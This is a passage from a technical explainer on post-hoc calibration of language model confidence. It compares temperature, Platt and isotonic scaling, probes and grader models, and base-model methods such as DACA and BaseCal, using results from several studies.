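| Platt scaling | 70% | 50% | 0 | 0.226 | 0.60 |

Isotonic regression would give the same result as Platt scaling here, and so would histogram binning with the two confidence levels in separate bins. The perfect fit is partly an artefact of the example. Platt scaling has two constants to adjust and only two confidence levels to match, and the correction is scored on the same answers used to fit it.

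The correction helps the earlier user, who gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one, and so acts only above 80% confidence. This user lost 30 by trusting the raw confidences. After the correction, no answer reaches 80%, so the user acts on none and loses nothing.

### Why a temperature stops at one half

Temperature scaling can fail badly when a model gets most of its answers wrong. Any confidence above 50% has a positive logit, and dividing a positive number by T leaves it positive, however large T is. The corrected confidence therefore approaches 50% but never goes below it. If every raw confidence is above 50% and the model's accuracy is lower than that, the average corrected confidence must exceed the accuracy by more than the distance from the accuracy to one half. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so

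$$\text{ECE} > \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}$$

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved this bound and tested it on 11 open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered school science and TruthfulQA questions and stated its confidence as a whole number. Shen fitted each correction on 200 questions. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the fitted temperature reached the maximum allowed value of 100. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, for example, got 25.5% of the science questions right. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, close to the bound of 0.245, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

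Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found the same pattern in two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Unlike MMLU, PopQA and NQOpen ask for facts without listing options. The researchers fitted each correction on half of the answers and measured ECE on the other half:

| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
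|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

An ECE of 0.302 on PopQA is about what we would expect if temperature scaling had moved every confidence close to 50% and the model had got about 20% of the questions right. On MMLU, temperature scaling worked as well as Platt scaling, which suggests that the model got at least about half of the questions right.

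Histogram binning made calibration worse on MMLU, which is hard to explain. PopQA and MMLU each have about 14,000 questions, so half of either set should be plenty to estimate the accuracy in each bin. The researchers' implementation may be the cause, since Lin and colleagues found the method nearly as good as Platt scaling.

The limit of one half applies to a single confidence that an answer is right. When a temperature rescales the probabilities of four lettered options, the limit is 25%, the accuracy of guessing. This helps explain how a single temperature of 2.5 could repair an RLHF model's token probabilities.

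#### A possible reason for the common shift

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied which parts of a network inflate its stated confidence, but their findings may also explain why an intercept is so effective. They took cases where a model was confident in a wrong answer, replaced that answer in the conversation with the true one, and traced which parts of the network responded. They used only cases where the replacement made the model much less confident. In Qwen2.5-3B, substituting a different plausible wrong answer lowered the internal preference for high confidence nearly as much as substituting the true one (by 7.7 and 8.5 on the researchers' scale). These components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model answered, whether or not it is right. If the inflation is similar for every answer, subtracting a constant would remove most of it.

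The researchers then weakened this signal directly while the model was stating its confidence. This is also post-hoc calibration, but it requires access to the network's activations. On PopQA, it reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to as little as 0.020. A weaker intervention left a higher ECE (0.063) but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161 for the setting with the lowest ECE. If the model got about 20% of the questions right, always reporting 20% would score 0.16, so the setting with the lowest ECE had removed nearly all the useful information from the confidence.

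### Low calibration error from an uninformative score

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, found a similar problem with fitted corrections. They asked language models to rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness, formality and hate speech. A rating counted as right if it was within a set distance of the human rating, for example 10 points. The figures below are for verbalized confidence, averaged over nine datasets:

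| Model | Raw ECE | Raw Brier | Platt ECE | Platt Brier | Temperature ECE | Temperature Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.533 | 0.485 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.431 | 0.419 | 0.024 | 0.193 | 0.212 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.517 | 0.493 | 0.018 | 0.179 | 0.225 | 0.250 |

Platt scaling often reduced ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03. The corrected confidences clustered near the model's overall accuracy, which the researchers call resolution collapse. Brier scores fell much less than ECE and stayed between 0.13 and 0.22. Little miscalibration was left, so almost all of the remaining Brier score came from uncertainty that the confidences did not resolve.

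Platt scaling had a lower Brier score than temperature scaling for every model and every kind of confidence the researchers tested. They nonetheless conclude that temperature scaling is better, because it keeps the confidences informative. But temperature scaling mostly left the Brier score near 0.25, the score for always reporting 50%, so it had probably reached the limit of one half.

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps all the answers in their original order, so it doesn't destroy information even when it bunches the confidences close together. If every corrected confidence is between 22% and 28%, the raw confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, even if it was misleadingly spread from 70% to 99%.

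### Why rescaling cannot improve the choice of which answers to trust

Suppose a correction g is strictly increasing, which means that a higher raw confidence always gets a higher corrected one. Temperature scaling has this property, and so does Platt scaling with a positive slope. For an answer with raw confidence c and any cut-off s on the raw scale,

$$g(c) \ge g(s) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c \ge s$$

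The answers with a corrected confidence of at least g(s) are therefore the same answers that had a raw confidence of at least s. Moving a cut-off that falls between two corrected values up to the higher one doesn't change which answers pass. So every cut-off on the corrected scale selects the same answers as some cut-off on the raw scale, and vice versa. The possible combinations of how many answers to trust and how many of those are wrong stay the same. AUROC is also unchanged, because it uses only the order of the scores.

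In the 100-answer example, the user has only three options, both before and after the correction. Acting on no answers gains nothing, acting on the 60 more confident ones loses 30, and acting on all 100 loses 90. The correction helped the user choose the best option, acting on none, but it did not create a group worth acting on. An editor who can check only 40 answers would check the same 40 as before.

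Shen's results show how restrictive this is for small models. Platt scaling reduced ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations, but the AUROC of the stated confidences was only between 0.47 and 0.66. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 89.2% of the science questions right with an AUROC of 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for telling those answers from the 10.8% it got wrong.

Shen then looked for cut-offs above which the model could answer without human review. A cut-off qualified if the 200 graded questions gave 95% certainty that at most 20% of the answers above it would be wrong. Only three combinations had one, and none did when the limit was 10%. Better calibration did not ensure success. After Platt scaling, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an ECE of only 0.027 on science questions, but no cut-off qualified. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 qualified on TruthfulQA with an ECE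 of 0.071. It answered 43.6% of the test questions itself and got 14.2% of those wrong. (A larger set of graded questions would probably have allowed more cut-offs, since part of the difficulty was ruling out luck.)

Selecting answers by confidence can also distort research that uses them. Wang, Deng and Yang had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes by whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, then estimated how the ratings varied with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's ratings. When they kept only ratings with confidence above 90, which was supposed to remove errors, the slope fell to 0.026, even further from the human result. Platt scaling would probably have lowered the confidences to well below 90, which might have led the researchers to distrust the filter, but it would not have given them a different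 set of sentences to select.

The same proof applies when a program generates several answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. As *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out, a strictly increasing correction never changes which answer the program keeps. In tests on models that classify code, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found large reductions in ECE and Brier score but usually only marginal improvements in choosing which predictions to keep.

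#### Information that the score does not contain

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, divide the expected Brier score into three parts to show what rescaling can reach:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{noise} + \text{hidden information} + \text{mapping error}$$

Noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew everything about the question and answer. Hidden information is the variation in accuracy among answers with the same confidence. Mapping error is the miscalibration term from the earlier split of the Brier score, and it is the only part that rescaling can reduce.

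Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 80% right, and all of its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Its Brier score is 0.17. Rescaling 90% to 80% makes the ECE zero but lowers the Brier score only to 0.16. All of the remaining 0.16 is due to information missing from the confidence score, because anyone who could recognize the questions that cause the confusion would know which answers were wrong. A method that reads the question or the model's activations could use this information to rank the wrong answers below the right ones. A function of the confidence alone can't do this because it gives every answer the same score.

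#### Ties and other exceptions

Isotonic regression and histogram binning never rank a less confident answer above a more confident one if the bins' accuracies rise with confidence, but they can create ties. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. A user who wants to check a fixed number of answers may then have to choose at random among many with the same confidence. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning when the aim is to decide which predictions to accept (*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, 2025). But merging levels can occasionally help when the raw confidence ranked them in the wrong order.

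A temperature can also change how questions rank by confidence when it acts on the probabilities of several options. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 to the options of a history question, and 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 to those of a law question. At a temperature of 2, the highest probability falls to 0.43 for the history question and 0.49 for the law question, so their order reverses. The history question loses more because it has three alternatives that gain probability, while the law question has only one serious alternative. Rabanser and Papernot describe this effect as limited. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but hardly changed how well confidence could be used to select correct predictions.

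### When the questions change

A correction fitted on one kind of question may be badly wrong for another. Shen found that the best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was 0.97 on school science, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The models typically stated high confidence on both sets but were much less accurate on TruthfulQA, so the same stated confidence needed a different correction.

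Shen also tested how well a correction can be shared across models and question sets. In the 14 combinations where temperature scaling did not reach its search limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for all of them and 0.155 with one for each question set. It fell to 0.072 only with a separate temperature for each model on each question set. Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE most on mathematical questions, but that fitted corrections transferred unevenly between datasets and between models.

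Confidence cut-offs transfer badly too. Shen took raw-confidence cut-offs that kept errors below 20% on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models' error rates exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a new temperature for TruthfulQA reduced the excess from 12.6 points to 0.9 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the excess stayed near 30 points because the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA.

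When graded answers to the new questions are not available, Dey and colleagues estimate correctness with a probe. They train the probe on questions with known answers, run it on ungraded answers to the new questions, and use isotonic regression to fit the correction to its predictions. The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors cancel at each level of confidence. But if it systematically overestimates accuracy on the new questions, the correction will too, however many ungraded answers the developer collects.

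### Temperatures that vary by task or token

Another way to handle changing questions is to adjust the temperature for each task. Thermometer, a method from 2024, trains a small auxiliary network on graded questions from earlier tasks, then uses it to predict a temperature for a new task from ungraded questions. The developer doesn't have to grade answers for every new task, but the result depends on whether the new task resembles the earlier ones.

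If the prompt contains solved examples, they can replace a separate set of graded answers for choosing the temperature. One baseline in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) has the model predict each example's label from the examples before it, then chooses the temperature that gives these predictions the lowest log loss. But a prompt has few examples, and if the model predicts all of them correctly, the best temperature is zero.

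Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for every token. They add one small network layer that reads the model's internal state at each position and outputs the temperature for the next token's probabilities. The most likely token stays the same, so the correction does not change what the model writes when it always picks that token. Because the temperature depends on more than the confidence, though, it can change the order of the answers. The ECEs for Llama-2-7b-Chat were:

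| Questions | No correction | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The researchers fitted both corrections on a general set of instructions and responses, so these results show only that the adaptive correction transferred better to new kinds of questions, not that it would outperform a single temperature fitted on questions like those in the test. On TriviaQA with the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat, the two corrections had almost the same ECE, and the single temperature had the better Brier score (0.185 compared with 0.200).

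Much of the improvement also came from a different loss function. When the model's most likely token is right, this loss is the ordinary log loss. When it is wrong, the loss rewards spreading probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Let α be the weight on wrong tokens and 1 − α the weight on right ones. If a token has a chance q of being right and the method could set its probability freely, the loss would be lowest at approximately

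$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,q}{(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,(1-q)}$$

At α = 0.5, the probability the loss favours equals q, so it is calibrated. At α = 0.1, a token with a 70% chance of being right would get a probability of about 95%. In the experiments, ECE on MMLU was 0.226 with the ordinary log loss, 0.197 with the new loss at α = 0.1, and 0.125 at α = 0.5. The new loss therefore reduced the error more than letting the temperature vary did.

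Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive temperatures on sampling-based confidence in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* and reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted each correction on the same kind of questions as the test, then sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The proof that rescaling preserves order does not apply here, because the temperature changes the token probabilities before the model generates the samples. Agreement among the answers may then increase much more for some questions than for others, so the questions' ranking can change.

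The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, judged against the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token:

| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | One fitted temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 | 0.834 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.740 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.575 |

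None of these temperatures changes the answer being judged, so the differences come from the confidence alone. Setting the temperature to 0.5, without any fitting, gave most of the gain on the two trivia sets. A single temperature can't adapt to particular words, but per-token temperatures can, and Lamb and colleagues think they adapt too closely to filler words, which are frequent in the fitting data but have little effect on an answer's meaning.

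The two studies are compatible if a per-token temperature helps mainly when the developer cannot fit a correction on the right kind of question. They also measured confidence differently, since Xie, Chen and colleagues used token probabilities and did not test sampling-based confidence.

Tests on a related problem suggest that good per-token temperatures exist but are hard to predict. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, and the process is faster when their probabilities match. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that choosing the best temperature for each token in hindsight would improve the match considerably. But the networks trained to predict those temperatures did no better than a single temperature for all tokens, and some did slightly worse.

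Changing the temperature can only sharpen or flatten the probabilities a model already assigns. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested how closely models' sampled outputs followed a target distribution, not how confident the models were in an answer. Even choosing the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results did not work as well as fine-tuning, because no temperature can raise a lower-ranked output above a higher-ranked one.

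## Can a second model supply the confidence?

A second model can assign different confidence to two answers that rescaling would score the same, because it uses information beyond the original confidence, such as the question, the text of the answer, or the numbers that the first model computes internally as it writes. It can also rank a right answer above a wrong one that originally scored higher. Second models usually learn from answers that people have marked right or wrong, but several methods published since 2025 use a base model instead of those marks.

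### Reading the model's activations

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A linear probe converts such a list, h, into a confidence:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Here w holds one weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. The developer marks a set of the model's answers right or wrong, then fits w and b to predict which are right. The usual loss is the log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a probe tends to be calibrated on questions like those in its training data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a separate probe to each layer, using the activations at the last token of a prompt that asks how confident the model is.

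Simple probes usually work as well as complicated ones. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes with two layers did no better than linear ones. But how a probe combines activations can greatly affect its calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared several designs on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. Probes that learned which tokens to weight most heavily ranked the forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Probes that used the covariances of the activations ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated. Probing at the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason, already gave an AUROC of about 0.76.

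It is less clear how much the activations add to what a developer could learn from the outputs. On factual questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a linear probe far better calibrated than verbalized confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared probes with several output-based confidences after applying Platt scaling to all of them. The linear probe had the best Brier score, 0.184, but the best output-based confidence scored 0.187, and the output-based confidences generally had lower ECE. Like repeated sampling, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* did not detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

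### Reading the question and the answer

The second model can also be a language model that grades the text of the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 marked answers from another model. They asked it whether each response was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. They trained one grader for each answering model, and a general grader on the answers of eight models together. The table compares the general grader with the answering model's own probability of "yes" on MMLU:

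| Answering model | ECE, own judgment | AUROC, own judgment | ECE, grader | AUROC, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.200 | 0.584 | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.861 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The grader's training data included no answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. For Llama3-70B and Phi-3-mini, the grader improved the ranking of answers by confidence, which rescaling could not have done. When answers were given only if confidence was high enough to keep errors at 5%, the grader's confidence gave 30% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own. Qwen3-32B's own confidence already ranked its answers almost as well as the grader's did, so rescaling could have supplied most of the gain for that model.

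Xiao and colleagues found little sign that a model has an advantage in judging its own answers. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, which the researchers attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. When the models saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness. A grader therefore works partly by checking the answer against its own knowledge. The wording of the response also helped the graders predict whether it was correct.

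Much simpler graders can also be useful. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models 20 times whether they would get a question right and used the share of "yes" replies as their confidence. Classifiers that used only surface features of the text matched or beat this confidence at ranking questions by how likely the model was to get them right on three of six benchmarks. Classifiers that used the text of the answer beat it on two more.

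The results for Llama3-70B show that the grader doesn't have to know more than the answering model. If it had to, a developer might as well let the grader answer. The grader had only 8 billion parameters and took about an eighth of a second per answer. But other verifiers can be large models themselves, and *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) notes that they add annotation costs and delay.

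A grader can rank answers to new questions well even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. On TriviaQA, the general grader trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.895 for a grader trained on TriviaQA itself, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA grader. A correction fitted on 5% of the TriviaQA answers, or about 700, lowered the general grader's ECE to 0.031. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports the same pattern for a probe moved from factual questions to mathematics. A developer who uses a second model on new questions may therefore need to rescale its probabilities.

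### One added layer

The extra layer in LITCAB, the method from Liu and colleagues described earlier, adds Wh + b to the token scores, where h is the list of last-layer activations. Because this adjustment depends on the activations, it can raise the confidence in one answer and lower it in another. The confidence in an answer is the geometric mean of its tokens' new probabilities.

For questions with short answers, the training data consist of the reference answer and three wrong answers sampled from the model. If the right answer has confidence p and a wrong one has confidence p′, the loss for that pair is

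$$\max(0,\; 1 + p' - p)$$

LITCAB improved Llama2-7B's calibration on all eight tasks in the researchers' benchmark, whose answers ranged from short phrases to paragraphs. It reduced average ECE by as much as 30%.

Minimizing this loss separates right answers from wrong ones more directly than it improves calibration. Because the confidences in the right answer (p) and the wrong answer (p′) are both between 0 and 1, 1 + p′ − p is never negative, and it is lowest when p is 100% and p′ is 0%. Like the absolute difference |p − y|, this loss never favours a confidence of 70%. The improvement in ECE probably depends on how little a single layer can learn and on when training stops, so longer training could reverse it.

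### Replacing the marks with a base model

Marked answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, where only experts can mark them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use a base model instead. Their method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), relies on the finding that base models are often calibrated on multiple-choice questions when their post-trained versions are overconfident. It has four steps:

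1. Give both models the same unmarked questions and record the probability each one assigns to every option.
2. Discard the questions on which the two models prefer different options.
3. On the remaining questions, find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.
4. Apply this temperature to all of the post-trained model's answers.

A two-option example shows why the second step is necessary. Suppose the base model gives A 70% and B 30%, while the post-trained model gives B 95%. No temperature can bring that 95% below 50%, so the closest match to the base model's 30% is an infinite temperature. Enough questions like this would push the fitted temperature too high and make the post-trained model underconfident on everything. Luo and colleagues observed this when they included the disagreements.

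They then tested DACA on MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of its 57 subjects. The average ECEs were:

| Model | No correction | DACA | Temperature from marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did better than ordinary temperature scaling fitted to marked answers for three of the four models, but temperature scaling was at a disadvantage because there were few marked answers per subject. MMLU has only about 250 questions per subject, so some of the remaining error is probably noise.

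Excluding disagreements creates another problem, because agreement between two models is evidence that their answer is right. In an invented example, a base model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 70 right. The post-trained model gives the same answer to 80 of them, and 64 of those answers are right. On the other 20 questions, the post-trained model gets 10 right. DACA would fit the post-trained model's confidence to 70% on the agreements, where its accuracy is 80%. If the same temperature also gave about 70% on the disagreements, where its accuracy is 50%, the average confidence would be about 70% and the overall accuracy 74%. The model would look nearly calibrated overall, even though its confidence was too low on the agreements and too high on the disagreements.

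### Making use of disagreements

DACA can discard a large share of the data. *SupportCal* found median disagreement rates of 28.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. When the researchers gradually put the disagreements back, ECE fell until about half were included and then rose, so some disagreements were useful for fitting the temperature.

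SupportCal keeps all the questions but weights them differently. Questions on which the models agree have a weight of 1. Suppose instead that the post-trained model chooses B, while its base model gives A 40% and B 30%. The base model's relative support for B is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If B's average relative support across other base models is 0.6, the question's weight is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. If the base model had given A 90% and B 3%, the weight would have been only 0.02.

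The paper also proves when the fitted temperature stays finite. For each question, it averages the post-trained model's option scores, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and subtracts their plain average. The temperature is finite exactly when the weighted average of these differences across questions is positive. Questions on which the two models strongly disagree tend to have negative differences, so they need small weights.

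The average ECEs show a modest improvement over DACA:

| Questions | No correction | Reordered options | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 models | 0.319 | 0.180 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA, 7 models | 0.264 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

The method in the "reordered options" column needs no base model. It averages the model's probabilities for the same question across different orders of the options. On MathQA it was slightly better than DACA on average, and better than SupportCal for three of the seven models. Part of what the base model seems to correct may therefore be sensitivity to option order.

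In their paper on Dual-Align, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the disagreement inside the network. They converted the activations at every layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the two models agreed, these probabilities were similar through most of the network, but the post-trained model ended with higher confidence. When they disagreed, the two models' probabilities usually diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

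The method fits a temperature with two objectives. One is DACA's, which matches the final probabilities. The other matches how the score of the model's chosen answer is distributed over the layers after the split, as measured by entropy. The larger the split on a question, the more weight the second objective gets. On MMLU, the ECEs were:

| Model | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from marked answers |
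|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

For Llama, matching only the final probabilities gave an ECE of 0.103, and matching only the entropies gave 0.061, so the combination matters. The paper's explanation is less convincing than its results. It interprets low entropy as a sign that the model settles on an answer early and rigidly keeps to it, but a score that rose early and then stayed level would be spread evenly over the layers and have high entropy.

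DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align use the base model only to choose a temperature. They can therefore do little better than a temperature fitted on enough marked answers, and they hardly change which answers rank highest. The DACA paper reports that accuracy above fixed confidence cut-offs rises after the correction. We should expect this even if the ranking didn't improve, because fewer answers pass the same cut-off when confidences are lower.

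### Scoring each answer with the base model

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) scores each answer by giving the base model the question and the post-trained model's answer, then averaging the probabilities the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. Disagreement between the models is no longer a problem, because the score applies to the answer the user receives. The method also works without lettered options, and it can change how answers rank by confidence.

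It requires running a second large model on every answer, so the researchers also built a cheaper version. They trained a single linear layer to convert the post-trained model's last activations into the ones the base model would have produced from the same text. The base model's output layer then turns the converted activations into token probabilities. Training this projection takes questions and generated answers but no marks. The ECEs on two sets of factual questions were:

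| Model and questions | No correction | Base model | Projection | Temperature from marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.130 |
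| Olmo2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.074 |

The base model's scores were nearly as well calibrated as those from a fitted temperature on TriviaQA, but they were poorly calibrated on Natural Questions. The evidence that they rank answers better is mixed. For Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.172 with the base model and 0.170 with the fitted temperature, so the base model's scores were no more informative. On MMLU, the Brier score was 0.147 with the base model and 0.202 with the fitted temperature. Both ECEs were below 0.04, so most of that difference must come from the base model's scores better separating right answers from wrong ones.

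The projection was also stable when the researchers trained it on one set of factual questions and tested it on another. Its average ECE hardly changed, while the ECE of a fitted temperature rose by 0.089. Unlike the projection, a temperature fitted on marked answers depends on how accurate the model is on those questions. Despite its stability, the projection remained overconfident on Natural Questions.

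### When the base model is a poor guide

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a calibrated reference model can reveal another model's miscalibration without known answers. Suppose a calibrated reference always forecasts 50%, while a stronger model forecasts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half. Because the reference is calibrated, half of the cases must come true. The stronger model's forecasts average only 40%, so it must be miscalibrated, whichever cases come true. The researchers prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two sets of forecasts could not both be calibrated. The proof assumes that the reference is calibrated, which cannot be confirmed without known answers.

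Their experiments include a case where the assumption fails. On CommonsenseQA, the base version of Ministral-3-8B had an ECE of 0.135, and the post-trained version had an ECE of 0.169. DACA reduced the latter only to 0.167 and made the Brier score slightly worse. Kong and colleagues sensibly suggest checking the reference on a small set of marked answers first, so the method sometimes still requires marking.

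Reasoning models are another difficulty. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated in their tests on mathematics and factual questions. This is plausible, since even base models' own answers are often miscalibrated when they reason first.

Their alternative uses a second answer from the same model in place of a base model. For each unmarked question, they generate two answers and record whether they agree. One record is very noisy, but many together are informative. If the answers with a token probability near 0.9 agree with a second answer 70% of the time, isotonic regression lowers their confidence to about 70%. The researchers can also train a probe to predict agreement, which can change how the answers rank by confidence. After fitting, the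 method needs only one answer per question. Its mathematical guarantee covers agreement rather than correctness, so a mistake that the model repeats will still get high confidence.

The developers of most closed models do not release the base versions, so Luo and colleagues used base models from other developers. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with base Gemma-3-12B and to 0.080 with base Llama-3-8B. They still needed GPT-4o's option probabilities, which many closed models do not provide. BaseCal's projection requires access to the post-trained model's activations and the base model's output layer.

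### Was calibration missing or lost?

These methods depend on a default output, the base model's token probability, already being calibrated on the task, so they are evidence against the general claim that language model outputs are miscalibrated by default. On a revised version of MMLU, Kong and colleagues measured ECEs of 0.021 to 0.053 for three base models and 0.127 to 0.253 for their post-trained versions. But the post-trained versions were about 5 percentage points more accurate, so developers have a good reason to use them and correct their confidence.

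BaseCal's projection is the best evidence that post-training hides some of this calibration rather than erasing it. The projection was trained without correctness labels, and it scores new answers using only the post-trained model's activations. The information it uses must therefore still be in those activations. Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost".

That conclusion does not extend to Natural Questions, where the base models' scores were themselves overconfident and could do little to restore calibration. This is consistent with the finding that base models' sampling-based confidence is calibrated when they answer directly, because BaseCal measures confidence differently. It averages the token probabilities that a base model assigns to another model's answer, and these depend on how the answer is worded.

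For GPT-4o, DACA used Gemma's base model as a convenient substitute for marked answers. That model was never a stage of GPT-4o's training, so the result can't be a recovery of calibration lost in post-training. DACA's success shows that GPT-4o's option probabilities needed a correction on MedMCQA, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was calibrated before post-training.

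## How are models trained to report calibrated confidence?

Unlike the methods described so far, calibration training changes the answering model's weights. A developer can use supervised fine-tuning on examples of the confidence the model should have had, or can let the model answer and state a confidence and then give it a reward that depends on both. Most of the supervised methods below train token probabilities, and most of the reward methods train verbalized confidence.

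### Learning from marked answers

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans began this line of work in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) by fine-tuning a model to state its confidence as a number. They also introduced the format of asking the model whether a given answer is true and taking the probability of "True" as the confidence. Later methods have largely built on these two formats.

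Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, give a reason to doubt that prompting can replace training. A base model learns to imitate human writing, and most people are poorly calibrated about subjects they don't know well. To test this, the researchers removed the options from MMLU, so that models from the LLaMA and Mistral families had to write their own answers. More accurate models were not better calibrated when prompted for a confidence. Their ranking improved slightly, but even the best of them was far behind LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest of the models that the researchers had trained to judge answers. (These are open models from 2023 and 2024. As *ConfidenceBench* found, some commercial models now do much better when asked.)

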